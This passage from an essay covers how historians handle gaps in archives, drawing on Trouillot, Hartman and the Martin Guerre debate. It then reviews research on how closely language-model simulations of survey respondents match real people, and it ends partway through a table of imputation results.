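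Fuentes uses the advertiser's description of Jane in a way he did not intend. Her country marks indicate that she had come from Africa, and the brand indicates that someone had marked her as property. Fuentes then reads the advertisement alongside maps, laws and descriptions of the town to work out what a fugitive would have had to pass, including the Cage, where the authorities held captured runaways. She calls this reading "along the bias grain", after the diagonal along which woven cloth stretches. A document supports each claim about Jane's surroundings, but the advertisement doesn't show why she left when she did or where she hoped to go.

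Ledgers kept by owners have the same limit, but owners did not keep every ledger. Hidden Literacies (2019), an online collection, includes the account book of Cesar Lyndon, an enslaved man in colonial Rhode Island. Before simulating the enslaved people of a town, a researcher should at least check whether any of them left a ledger.

### Ruins, maps and oral tradition

Trouillot thought that Christophe had named his palace after the colonel he killed at or very near the site, though he had no statement from Christophe saying so. A 1786 map shows that the plantation where the colonel died adjoined the one where the palace now stands, which makes coincidence hard to believe. Trouillot also cites an oral history from Dahomey, in West Africa, about a ruler who killed an enemy named Da, built a palace over the body and called it Dahomy, "Da's belly". Christophe admired Dahoman warriors and stationed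 150 of his Royal-Dahomets at Sans Souci, so "chances are", Trouillot writes, that he knew the story. That caution is appropriate, because Christophe could easily have heard it but may not have.

Trouillot uses a silence as evidence against the Potsdam theory. The geographer Karl Ritter visited the palace eight days after Christophe's death, described it in detail and called one feature after another "European", but never mentioned Potsdam. Such a silence is evidence if the witness would have known about the thing and had a reason to mention it. Ritter, a German speaker and careful observer, seems to meet both conditions.

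But Trouillot's own chapter shows how such an argument can go wrong. The French general Pamphile de Lacroix knew both Christophe and the colonel, and recorded a conversation with Christophe about the colonel. Sixty pages later he mentioned the palace without remarking on the connection. If de Lacroix could leave out a link that Trouillot believes is real, Ritter could have left one out too. The case for the colonel is still stronger, mainly because the map supports it.

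Historians can also estimate how reliable an oral tradition is by checking it against written accounts. Local guides told Trouillot about the palace's feasts, the lives lost building it and its waterworks, and most of the substance matched what early visitors had written. One old guide was wrong that Christophe "made water flow within these walls", but the palace did have an artificial spring and extensive waterworks. The guides rarely volunteered that Sans Souci was also a man's name. A historian can therefore place some trust in the guides on points that no visitor wrote about, but less on anything that reflects badly on a national hero.

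Archaeology does not depend on anyone having written anything down. Hannes Schroeder and colleagues (2009) analysed the remains of 25 enslaved people from the burial ground of Newton plantation in Barbados. Tooth enamel forms in childhood and keeps a chemical signature of local rock and water. Most of the 25 seem to have grown up on the island, but seven had signatures inconsistent with a Barbadian childhood and had probably come on slave ships. These people may have left no words at all, but another laboratory can test the result. The evidence is narrow, since teeth can show that someone crossed an ocean but not what she thought of the place where she arrived.

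### Speaking for people who cannot object

The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak doubted that scholars could close this last gap by speaking on behalf of the missing. In *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988), "subaltern" means, roughly, someone so far down a social order that its institutions have no place for anything she says. Spivak points out that "represent" has two meanings. A painter represents a sitter by making a likeness, and a member of parliament represents voters by acting for them. Intellectuals who describe the oppressed tend to start speaking for them without noticing.

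Her main historical case is *sati*, the burning of a Hindu widow on her husband's pyre, which the British banned in Bengal in 1829. She sums up the British version as "White men are saving brown women from brown men". The custom's Indian defenders replied that the women wanted to die. Each side attributed a wish to the widows, but the records of the argument contain almost nothing from the widows themselves, and more documents from either side would not change that.

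Spivak also tells of Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. Bhaduri belonged to an armed group fighting for independence and had been unable to go through with a political killing. She was menstruating when she died, and Spivak argues that she had waited for this so that nobody could blame an illicit pregnancy. When Spivak asked relatives about her decades later, they still put the death down to illicit love. Spivak concluded that "the subaltern cannot speak", a sentence she later called inadvisable.

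Critics have objected that Spivak herself worked out what Bhaduri meant, so the message had not vanished. That seems right, and it leaves a narrower, more useful claim that Bhaduri left a sign but the people around her preferred a ready-made story. A simulated widow raises both of Spivak's worries, because its answer is a likeness that a researcher treats as a proxy, and no actual widow can complain that it misrepresents her.

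Saidiya Hartman's critical fabulation is openly speculative narrative about people the archive omits or distorts, constrained by what the archive contains. She describes it in *Venus in Two Acts* (2008), an essay about two girls who died on the slave ship Recovery. In 1792 a London court tried the captain, John Kimber, for murdering them. The ship's surgeon testified that Kimber had flogged one girl severely over several days. The other girl comes up in a few questions during cross-examination, which establish that the crew called her Venus and that she was ill. The jury acquitted Kimber of both murders.

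Hartman had given Venus two sentences in an earlier book. In the essay she admits that she had wanted to write more, and she briefly imagines a scene in which one girl holds the other as she dies and a sailor who sees them later says they were friends. Then she withdraws it. No sailor said this, and she decides that the scene was meant to comfort herself and was at odds with what a slave ship was. She ends by leaving the girls as she found them, "Two girls, alone."

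Hartman's method lets a writer rearrange the known events, tell them from contested points of view, and imagine "what might have happened or might have been said". She recommends the subjunctive, the grammatical mood of doubt and possibility. But she also requires "narrative restraint", which means refusing to fill the gaps or provide an ending, and she says the aim is "not to give voice to the slave". Her sources are trial transcripts, ledgers and captains' logs that recorded the girls as cargo, and she does not think that arranging them more sympathetically can recover the girls' thoughts. No autobiographical account survives from any woman who endured the Atlantic crossing as a captive, so she could not use one instead. She also accuses herself of making another demand on the girl by requiring her life to teach a lesson.

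One could object that Hartman's imagined embrace still affects readers after she takes it back, because they remember it, and a careless reader may remember it as history. This is a real risk, but anyone who rereads the essay can see exactly which part she made up and why she gave it up. The scene shows how strongly a writer wants to console herself, which is useful to know before reading any reconstruction, whether by a person or a language model.

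### How much invention: the case of Martin Guerre

Hartman wrote about people whose thoughts nobody could check. Historians had already debated a similar problem in 1988, when the *American Historical Review* printed an attack on one of the decade's most popular works of history alongside a reply from the book's author.

Martin Guerre was a peasant in Artigat, in the foothills of the Pyrenees, who abandoned his wife, Bertrande de Rols, and their baby son. Eight years later a man arrived and said he was Martin. Bertrande took him back, and they lived together for more than three years and had a child. Then Martin's uncle Pierre and others accused the man of being an impostor. He had almost persuaded the high court in Toulouse that he was genuine when the real Martin appeared. The impostor, Arnaud du Tilh, was hanged in 1560. The full testimony is lost, so what Bertrande said survives only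 through court officials. The fullest account is by one of the judges, Jean de Coras, who thought du Tilh had fooled her.

Natalie Zemon Davis argued in *The Return of Martin Guerre* (1983) that Bertrande knew Arnaud du Tilh was not her husband and helped him pose as Martin, whether or not the two ever said so aloud. Davis told her readers that the book was partly invention, "held tightly in check by the voices of the past". Finlay (1988) replied in *The Refashioning of Martin Guerre* that the sources had not constrained her invention on the central question of Bertrande's complicity. The court heard 180 witnesses, and apparently none of them suggested that Bertrande was an accomplice. The judges declared her child legitimate, and du Tilh begged her pardon in his final confession for deceiving her. Davis had written that the judges discussed at length whether to prosecute Bertrande, but Finlay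 found no evidence that they had.

Finlay thought the whole theory rested on one remark, that a wife could not mistake "the touch of the man on the woman". He answered it with Davis's own chronology. The couple could not consummate their marriage for about nine years, and Martin left when their son was a few months old. Bertrande would have been comparing the stranger with a few months' experience from eight years before, while Martin's sisters and the whole village were welcoming him home.

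Finlay's deepest objection was to Davis's method. Davis believed that peasant women often had to manoeuvre quietly in a world men controlled, and Finlay thought she had simply read this pattern into Bertrande. Even if the pattern was real, she still had to show that Bertrande fitted it.

In *On the Lame*, Davis (1988) answered with four arguments from the legal sources that Bertrande had colluded with du Tilh. He greeted almost everyone in Artigat by name and reminded them of things they had done together ten or twenty years earlier. His build was quite different from Martin's. The other two arguments were Bertrande's behaviour after the first accusations and her testimony at Toulouse, which helped him convince the court. Du Tilh named two of Martin's friends as informants, but Coras, the judge, thought no amount of coaching could have prepared him to recognise so many faces, and suspected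 magic. Davis thought it more likely that someone in the family was helping him, above all Bertrande.

Davis also had an account by a law clerk, Guillaume Le Sueur, which she said Finlay had not seen. Le Sueur reported that Bertrande was uneasy when she first saw the stranger and turned away, and that she embraced him only after he recalled their talk on the wedding night and the white hose he had left in a chest. Davis supplemented her core sources with village archives, criminal registers and printed accounts of the region. She argued that this was the best anyone could do for people who mostly could not write, and she would settle for "conjectural knowledge and possible truth" until something better came along. She thought Finlay was demanding explicit words that a woman in Bertrande's position would never have left.

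Some of the evidence fits whether Bertrande was deceived or complicit. Du Tilh would have begged her pardon if he had deceived her, and he might well have done the same to protect her. Her first hesitation is consistent with her being convinced later or deciding later to pretend. The greetings are better evidence, since they are much easier to explain if du Tilh had a well-informed helper, but they don't show who the helper was, and Davis's own list of candidates includes Pierre and the sisters. Finlay is right that the case for Bertrande as the helper is weaker than the book's narrative made it seem. But the silence of 180 witnesses proves less than he supposed, as Davis argues, because a successful deception would have produced the same silence.

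The idea also had more precedent than Finlay thought. Davis cites a French retelling from the 1860s that discusses what Bertrande knew, and *Le faux Martin Guerre*, a later German study, finds the idea implicit in an eighteenth-century version.

Readers can see how Davis reached her conclusion, though it may be wrong. To illustrate how Bertrande might have coached the impostor, she invented a line about a neighbour, Catherine Boeri, bringing Bertrande and her husband a drink on their wedding night. She presented the line as hypothetical and explained in a footnote that the real testimony is lost. She conceded that her original book had been less open, because she had wanted it to read like a detective story and had put most of the evidence in the notes.

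### Could a model work to the same standards?

Historians disagree about how far conjecture may go, but Davis, Finlay and Hartman would probably all accept that a writer must label it. Trouillot says that an account of a massacre published with forged documents behind it would be "a fake" and not fiction. Museums can mark conjecture physically. Hume's *Navigating Archival Silences Through Art* describes a 2024 exhibition in Newport, Rhode Island, about five freed people. The curators commissioned artworks that imagined the lives of three of them and hung these beside church registers, probate papers and manumission records, so visitors could tell the artworks from the documents.

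A model's output can meet this standard crudely with the label "simulated" at the top of the page, but marking the right sentences is harder. A persona prompt also asks the model to answer in the first person, as a witness giving testimony would. In 2024, critics of Khan Academy's Harriet Tubman chatbot complained that it modernised the abolitionist's language and sensibility. Skarpelis argues that such a simulation "does not stand in for missing archives, it overwrites them".

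A second standard is to show what constrains the conjecture, as Fuentes does with the advertisement and the map. A model that works from a fixed set of documents and must cite one for each claim could partly meet this standard, if somebody checks the citations. A plain persona answer can't, because it isn't tied to any particular passage. Ginzburg's method doesn't work on such answers either. Moduco's odd mention of fennel was a clue to what people in Friuli believed, but Skarpelis points out that an oddity in synthetic output is a clue to the model's training or limits. If a simulated peasant mentioned fennel, the sensible next step would be to look for the trial record it came from.

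Models should be better at keeping rival readings open, since a user can ask for Finlay's case and then for Davis's. But counting the answers can mislead, because Davis's version became a famous book alongside a successful film, while Finlay's appeared in an academic journal. If 80 out of 100 runs produced the answer that Bertrande knew, the figure might only reflect which version more people had written about.

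Simulation is least suited to the standard of treating silence itself as evidence about power. The missing births show that an overseer did not think a sickly baby worth recording until it had survived, and the colonel's single entry shows whom a French general thought worth recording. If a model fills in the births and writes the colonel a diary, the result may be more complete and even roughly accurate, but a reader who sees only the result loses the evidence that the gaps provided.

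Researchers can avoid this by keeping generated text separate from the record and leaving the gaps visible. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) proposes a machine version of Hartman's practice that is meant to stay within the evidence. A model could also search thousands of plantation books for long intervals between births that suggest an unrecorded child, and a historian could then check the books it flags.

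## How well simulated respondents match living people

Researchers can't check a simulation of dead people by asking them questions, but they can ask living people, and since 2022 they have compared language models with survey respondents many times. Most of these comparisons are close to a best case for the models, because the respondents are often Americans, the training text contains a great deal by people like them, and pollsters have asked similar questions for decades. A model that fails to match living Americans would be hard to trust on Gaulish farmers, but a model that matches Americans might still get the farmers wrong. Models also change within months, so each result applies only to the models tested.

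### GPT-3 and the American voter

Argyle and colleagues made the first large comparison when they introduced silicon sampling. They had to correct the model's mix of people and also show that GPT-3 could imitate each kind of person. They proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. The first is a social science Turing test, in which readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. The second, backward continuity, requires that readers be able to work out from an answer what kind of person the prompt described. The third, forward continuity, requires the answer to follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. The fourth, pattern correspondence, requires the answers to show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data.

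Both continuity tests compare the answer only with the prompt, so a simulated druid could easily pass them. Pattern correspondence is much more informative, but checking it requires human data.

In an experiment by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 read a short first-person backstory based on a real survey participant and then listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Given the backstory of a young, white, upper-class man who was a strong Republican, it described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. The researchers hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists, some by GPT-3 and some by the original participants. The judges thought that people had written 61.7 percent of the participants' lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They also guessed the list-writer's party better than chance, though their accuracy was about seven percentage points lower for GPT-3's lists.

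In another experiment, GPT-3 completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" after a backstory with up to ten facts about an ANES participant, including party and ideology. Its completions gave Mitt Romney 39.1 percent of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4 percent among the participants, and Donald Trump 43.2 percent in 2016, compared with 47.7 percent. The training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 result was a real prediction. It gave Trump 47.2 percent, compared with 41.2 percent among the participants. GPT-3 matched the individual participant's vote 85 to 89 percent of the time.

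Many of the votes were easy to predict. Anyone who knows that a person is a strong Republican can guess how they voted, and GPT-3 was right about strong partisans 97 percent of the time. For pure independents in 2020 it was right 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also expect independents to be hard to predict. That's fair, but the gap suggests that GPT-3 did well mainly when the vote was nearly obvious from the backstory, and historians rarely have backstories that informative.

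They also gave GPT-3 a participant's answers to eleven survey questions and had it fill in a twelfth. They measured the association between pairs of answers using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). GPT-3's values differed from the human ones by 0.026 on average, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel in such an average. They concluded that once researchers have established fidelity for a topic, they can use such models "prior to or in the absence of human data".

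### Good averages, too little variety

James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with a newer model and were much less impressed. In 2023 they had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt the profiles of 7,530 ANES participants and rate groups such as Muslims, liberals and Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every average rating fell within one standard deviation of the human average, but this is a generous test, since a standard deviation here is around 20 points or more. The model also ranked the groups in roughly the right order. However, its ratings varied far less than the human ratings, and the simulated partisans were more hostile to the other side than real ones.

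Bisbee and colleagues found a worse match when they ran the same regressions on both sets of data to see how age, income, party and other traits predicted each rating. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48 percent differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated data might therefore report that older people feel warmer towards a group when they actually feel colder. The same prompts also produced different ratings in July 2023 than they had in April, before OpenAI updated the model.

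Julien Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found that the language models they tested varied their answers too little from one demographic group to another. The errors favoured different groups depending on the model and the topic, rather than consistently favouring the people who wrote most of the training text. The researchers call this pattern "machine bias". In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) reproduced these results from the original materials. On happiness, for example, Mixtral-8x7B produced only about 29 percent of the variation between groups found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs and values.

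For a historian, this is worse than a consistent bias. The steward in the invented district misjudged the labourers, but his notebook was still useful because he probably erred in a known direction. If a model may err in either direction depending on the topic, knowing its error on questions about trust doesn't help to correct its answers about religion.

A model can match the overall average and still get groups wrong. Suppose that 20 percent of young people, 50 percent of the middle-aged and 80 percent of the old attend church weekly, and that the three groups are equal in size. One model predicts 50 percent for every group. Another predicts 20 percent for the young, 80 for the middle-aged and 50 for the old. Both models get the overall average right and miss the group rates by an average of 20 points. But the first model shows no differences between groups. The second shows as much variation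 as there really is, but swaps the rates of the middle-aged and the old.

da Silva and colleagues therefore score three things separately. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the model's and the survey's answers for each group. Adaptability is how closely the amount of variation between groups matches the survey's. Structure is how well the model reproduces which groups are similar and which are far apart. They tested six open models, each as released and after fine-tuning towards Germany and towards Mexico, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the older Mixtral, on four questions in five countries. Over 164 combinations of model, question and way of collecting answers, the median accuracy was about 0.83 and the median structure score about 0.06.

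Giving every group the survey's overall average matched or beat the model's accuracy in 157 of the 164 cases, so an accuracy of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. More variation between groups didn't help much. Of nine cases in which an unmodified model exaggerated the differences between groups, only one had a structure score above 0.1.

Fine-tuning on national survey answers helped little. After training on Mexicans' answers to other questions, the models moved closer to the Mexican average but got no better at reproducing the differences among Mexicans. The prompts were all in English, which may have hurt their performance.

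### Comparing whole people

A simulated sample can have the right share of churchgoers and the right share of socialists, yet combine these answers in ways that real people don't. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) devised a test for this, the respondent coverage gap, in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*.

Each person is represented as a list of 100 answers. The distance between two people is the average distance between their answers to each question. On a rating scale, for example, the distance is the gap between the two ratings as a share of the scale. On a question with unordered options, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't.

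Kumagae and Kaneko then take 100 real people with certain attributes in common, such as women in their thirties, and have a model simulate 100 people with the same attributes. For each real person, they find the nearest simulated one. Most real people may have a close match, so the researchers look at the badly served ones and take the 95th percentile of these distances. They do the same among the real people alone, measuring from each to the nearest other real person. The respondent coverage gap is

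95th-percentile distance from real people to simulated people / 95th-percentile distance from real people to other real people.

If the two distances were 0.36 and 0.30, for example, the gap would be 0.36 / 0.30 = 1.2. A simulated sample as good as another sample of real people should score about 1. Kumagae and Kaneko tested a second sample of real people, and it scored about 1.

The test used data on Americans from the World Values Survey and the 2024 ANES. It compared six models (gpt-5.4-nano, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Qwen3.5-9B, gemma-4-12B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.3-70B) and two methods that use no language model. One of these methods draws each answer independently, at the rate real people gave it, so it can easily produce a devout person who never prays. The other, a Gaussian copula, uses the same rates but also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

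| Where the comparison people came from | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws from human answer shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with answer shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The comparison favors the copula and the independent draws, since Kumagae and Kaneko fitted both to the same people they then scored them against, while the models saw only attributes. The last row is more informative about the models because the researchers corrected the models' answers to each question to match the human shares. With that correction, the models did slightly better than independent draws, so they capture something about which answers go together, but less than a table of correlations does. This correction is impossible for an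 unrecorded population, which has no human shares to match.

The models failed in different ways. Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one. Llama's simulated people clustered around typical Americans, leaving unusual ones without a match. On the ANES, gpt-5.4-nano and Qwen tended to produce people unlike anyone in the survey. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) had reported similar faults, which they called flattening and misportrayal, in simulations of identity groups.

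Simulating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that scale still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws had almost reached 1. If the current trend continued, the models would need at least half a million simulated people.

### The typical answer for a profile

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, offer an explanation for why simulations can match group averages but not individuals' answers. They took 14,000 participants from 28 countries in the European Social Survey, described each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with that person's own.

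The two models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. Real people's answers correlated with the profile average at only 0.44, because people with the same profile disagree. The models gave something close to the typical answer for a profile, and did so more consistently than real people do. Differences between profiles produced variation in Gemini's answers equal to 62 percent of the total variation in human answers, and 47 percent for GPT-5-mini. Among the people themselves, profile differences accounted for only 19 percent of that variation.

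Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't reproduce the differences between people who share a profile. The variation between runs was only 12 percent as large as the human variation that the profile left unexplained. This supports the earlier doubt about treating 100 runs of one tribal profile as 100 people.

The models also relied heavily on a few attributes, above all the person's stated values. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential attribute, the models relied on the next most influential one instead in 13 of 15 questions. If models treat a profile as thin as a line in the 1850 slave schedules the same way, its few facts would determine the simulated answers far more than they determined what any real person thought.

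An average answer can still be useful to a historian who wants to know what most farm labourers thought and doesn't need individual views. But, as in the invented district, the average among people who left a written record might differ from the average among those who didn't.

### Smaller and more specific groups

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) report the most optimistic evidence on averages in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked GPT models what share of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, and compared the estimates with ratings from members of each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. Models also did better than individual people who tried to guess the group's view, including members of the group.

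A model can estimate a group's opinion as well as four of its members do and still be far off. Suppose half of a group would call a comment toxic. One member's yes or no, taken as an estimate of that share, is off by 50 percentage points, and the average of four members' answers is typically off by 25. A model that always missed by 25 points would therefore do as well as four people, though it would have to be more accurate to match them if members mostly agreed. Asking sixteen members would cut the typical error to about 12 points, but asking the model sixteen times would not remove its bias. An estimate as accurate as four members' answers would still be very useful for a group with no living members.

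Whether such an estimate is possible depends on how well simulations match smaller groups. Amin and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS:120B on ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. The error rose steadily as the target group became more specific, for instance from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. It also generally rose as groups became rarer, and was higher for Black Americans than for white Americans. Part of the first trend could be noise in the human averages, because the data set has only a little over a hundred ratings per conversation and a very specific group's average may come from a handful of people. But the researchers had predicted both trends, reasoning that a model has less text to draw on for such groups, or text that is mostly stereotypes.

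Human guessers beat most of the models at one task that historians care about, which was predicting how men and non-binary people differed in their reactions to particular comments. A model can estimate each group's average well and still estimate the difference between them poorly.

Results from outside the United States also depend heavily on the label in the prompt, in this case the country's name. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested two open models on 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the prompt gave demographic details without the country's name, the simulated country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones, so they didn't indicate which countries would score higher. Adding the name raised the median correlation to 0.52, but richer profiles brought no consistent improvement.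 Estimating each country's average from its region's survey average worked better than using the models.

Naming a country such as Hungary helps a model simulate its people because the model has learned from a great deal of text about it. The model has learned from less text about the Machiguenga. For a people who left only pots and were named by archaeologists, almost no text could indicate what they thought.

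Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, compared 2,012 World Values Survey participants in Singapore with 30 GPT-5.4 simulations of each. The simulated averages differed from the human ones by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. But the simulated answers had less than a quarter of the spread of the human answers. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), real Singaporeans gave benefits fraud an average of 2.51, while every simulated Singaporean gave it 1. The simulated Singaporeans also all gave 1 to theft, bribery, terrorism, political violence, other violence and a man beating his wife.

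Homosexuality was an exception, where the model's answers had about two thirds of the spread of people's answers. Lam and colleagues suggest that this reflects an ongoing moral dispute in Singapore. The uniform answers on other topics may partly come from the later training that makes models inoffensive, though the study did not test this. Such uniformity is a problem for simulating a past society that tolerated wife-beating or disagreed about it, since the simulated respondents all condemned it even where some living people did not.

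Accuracy also varied within Singapore. Lam and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2026), who found that simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

### Can the trend reach people with almost no text?

These trends can't be used to estimate the error for groups with almost no text, though it may often be huge. One reason is that Amin and colleagues rank groups by their share of the population, while a historian would need their share of the text. The two can be very different. Peasants made up most of medieval Europe's population but wrote almost nothing that survives, while a small number of monks wrote a great deal.

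The source of error may also change when a group left no text at all. A model has a little relevant text for a small living group, which it uses imperfectly, but it can simulate the hunters of Doggerland only from what other people wrote. Its error then depends on how much the hunters differed from those people, which may be very little on whether they loved their children and a lot on who could own land. A curve that relates error to a group's rarity doesn't measure those differences.

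Even the rarest groups in these studies, such as Malay Singaporeans in their late thirties, are poor substitutes for unrecorded ones because their members and relatives can write online. A more relevant test would compare living groups of similar size, some that write a lot and some that write almost nothing, with interviewers collecting the true answers from both. This would at least measure how error varies with how much a group writes, although the people who write little would still have neighbours who write.

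### Different settings, different conclusions

A researcher who simulates people has to choose a model, how much demographic detail to include, whether to ask the questions together or one at a time, and the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tried 252 combinations of such choices to simulate 85 real people who had completed two psychological scales. One scale measured belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other measured gut feelings towards Black and white Americans.

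Scores on the two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real people, but among the simulated ones the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 depending on the settings. The most accurate combination, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. Settings that did well at one task, such as ranking people on a scale, often did badly at another.

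The human correlation was also imprecise, because 85 people is a small sample. When Cummins repeatedly split them in half and used one half to estimate the other's correlation, the median error was 0.24, against 0.26 for the simulations. The simulations were therefore about as accurate as a sample of 40-odd real people. That is a decent result, but the settings that most often had smaller errors than the human halves included little or no demographic information, so those simulated people barely represented anyone in particular. A larger human sample would also have reduced the human error.

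Cummins then tried 66 alternative set-ups of the experiment in which GPT-3 filled in a twelfth answer. The correlation between human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Argyle and colleagues' close match was therefore one of many possible results, some of them much weaker.

A researcher who simulates a population that left no records, such as the druids, can't check which settings work, and after trying several may keep the one that best fits their own idea of druids. Averaging over all the settings avoids that choice, and in Cummins's first study it gave 0.21, close to the human 0.26. But one success on a noisy target is weak evidence, and averaging can't remove an error that all the settings share. Lam and colleagues compared asking GPT-5.4 all the questions at once with asking a few at a time, and in 24 of 27 cases both methods missed the human average in the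 same direction.

### Newer models, richer profiles and interviews

Defenders of silicon samples can reply, with some justification, that many of these tests used small or old models and thin descriptions. Kumagae and Kaneko tried the larger gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview on a subset of their groups. Both did very slightly better than independent draws on the ANES, by 0.016 at most, and gpt-5.4 also did better than its smaller version on the World Values Survey. Showing the models all the answers they had already given as a person, instead of up to three, narrowed the gap for every model on both surveys. But no setting they tried beat the Gaussian copula, and the larger models' simulated respondents clustered more closely around typical people.

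Those tests used ordinary prompts, and more elaborate methods can do better. Suchecki and Florès describe work by Maier and colleagues (2025), who had models react to new personal-care products in free text. Software then turned each reaction into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 product surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced people's product rankings about 90 percent as reliably as people repeat their own answers. The simulated ratings also had a realistic spread, so the bunching seen in other simulated answers can be avoided. However, ranking products such as toothpaste for consumers about whom plenty of text exists is very different from inferring the politics of a cane-cutter who left no written record.

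The most ambitious improvement is to interview the people first, which gives a model information that no list of demographics contains. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulated people from interviews with Americans, then tested them on answers to the General Social Survey that the models had not seen. According to Kumagae and Kaneko, Park and colleagues warn that such simulated people can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes are related across the whole sample.

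Results for other digital twins are more modest. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 preregistered studies by Peng and colleagues (2026), in which twins built from rich personal data correlated with their human originals at about 0.2 on average. More data made the relative differences between twins more accurate but did not recover people's exact answers. Chen and colleagues (2026) compared simulations with 67,201 people in 74 countries. The models reproduced most of the differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural differences, which matter most for a distant society.

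Historians can use newer models as they come out, but they can't interview the dead. For people known only from fragmentary records, a trial record might serve as a poor substitute for an interview. Battista Moduco's testimony contains more of his own beliefs than a census entry would, and a model given his words might simulate him more accurately. But the inquisitors asked him about witches, so his testimony would be little help in simulating his views on taxes, and his neighbours who stayed out of court left even less.

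## Experiments that hide known survey answers

Tests on living people usually score a model on the people who answered the survey. People missing from an archive tend to differ from those in it, so a model could predict randomly chosen answers well and still be wrong about the answers a historian lacks.

Researchers can build that difference into a test. They start with a survey in which everybody answered, delete some answers by a rule they choose, have a model fill the gaps, and compare the model's answers with the deleted ones. If the rule removes disapproving answers more often than approving ones, the remaining data are biased by a known amount. In the invented district, this would be like collecting letters from all 1,000 adults and then burning most of the ones that complained about the church court. The surviving letters would show 70 percent approval, but the experimenter would know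 that the true figure was 38 percent.

Holtdirk and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2026, imputing more than five million answers. Their main data were 140 questions from 14 rounds of the Pew Research Center's American survey panel, on topics such as guns, privacy and race. They also used German election surveys from 2021 and 2025 and an American health survey from 2024. For each question, they drew 500 people who had answered it and deleted half of the answers under each of five rules. One rule deleted answers completely at random. Two made deletion depend on information available to the models, which in the Pew data was the person's political ideology (missing at random). The last two made deletion depend on the answer itself, with high answers more likely to be deleted under one rule and low answers under the other (missing not at random).

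Six open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, then filled in the missing answers. They were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, three versions of Qwen3, Olmo-3-7B and GLM-4.7-Flash. In the Pew tests, each model received twelve background facts about a person, including age, religion, party and ideology, and assigned a probability to each possible answer. Software then picked an answer at random according to those probabilities. In some runs, the prompt also included 10 or 100 similar people whose answers had not been hidden.

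The main comparison method was a standard statistical routine called MICE with predictive mean matching. It predicts each missing answer by regression, finds five people with similar predictions whose real answers are known, and copies the answer of one of them.

### Whether the interval contains the truth

After filling the gaps, Holtdirk and colleagues used the slope of a straight line to measure how strongly people's answers to the question were related to their political ideology. They compared this slope with the one among everyone who had answered. Analysts normally report such a slope with a 95 percent interval. If the method is sound, about 95 of every 100 such intervals should contain the true value. The share that do is called coverage. At 78 percent coverage, 22 of every 100 intervals miss the true value, although the user expects only 5 to miss it. Width also matters, because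 very wide intervals can reach high coverage without being much use.

To get an honest width, analysts fill in the data several times and see how much the result moves. This is multiple imputation. With five filled-in copies, Rubin's formula is

total variance = average variance within a copy + (1 + 1/5) × variance between copies.

Suppose the five copies give slopes of 0.30, 0.34, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.46, each with a standard error of 0.05. The variance within a copy is 0.0025 and the variance between copies is 0.004. The total variance is 0.0025 + (1 + 1/5) × 0.004 = 0.0073, which raises the standard error to about 0.085. If a model filled in the same answers every time, the variance between copies would be zero and the analyst would report a standard error of 0.05, as if no answers had been missing.

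The table gives results for the Pew questions. The errors and widths are medians.

| Method | Coverage, random deletion | Coverage, deletion by ideology | Coverage, deletion by the answer itself | Error, deletion by the answer itself | Interval width, deletion by the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.026 | 0.156 |
| Ignore people with deleted answers | 0.957 | 0.914 | 0.886 | 0.062 | 0.254 |
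| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.763 | 0.651 | 0.778 | 0.049 | 0.186 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 10 examples | 0.907 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.049 | 0.224 |
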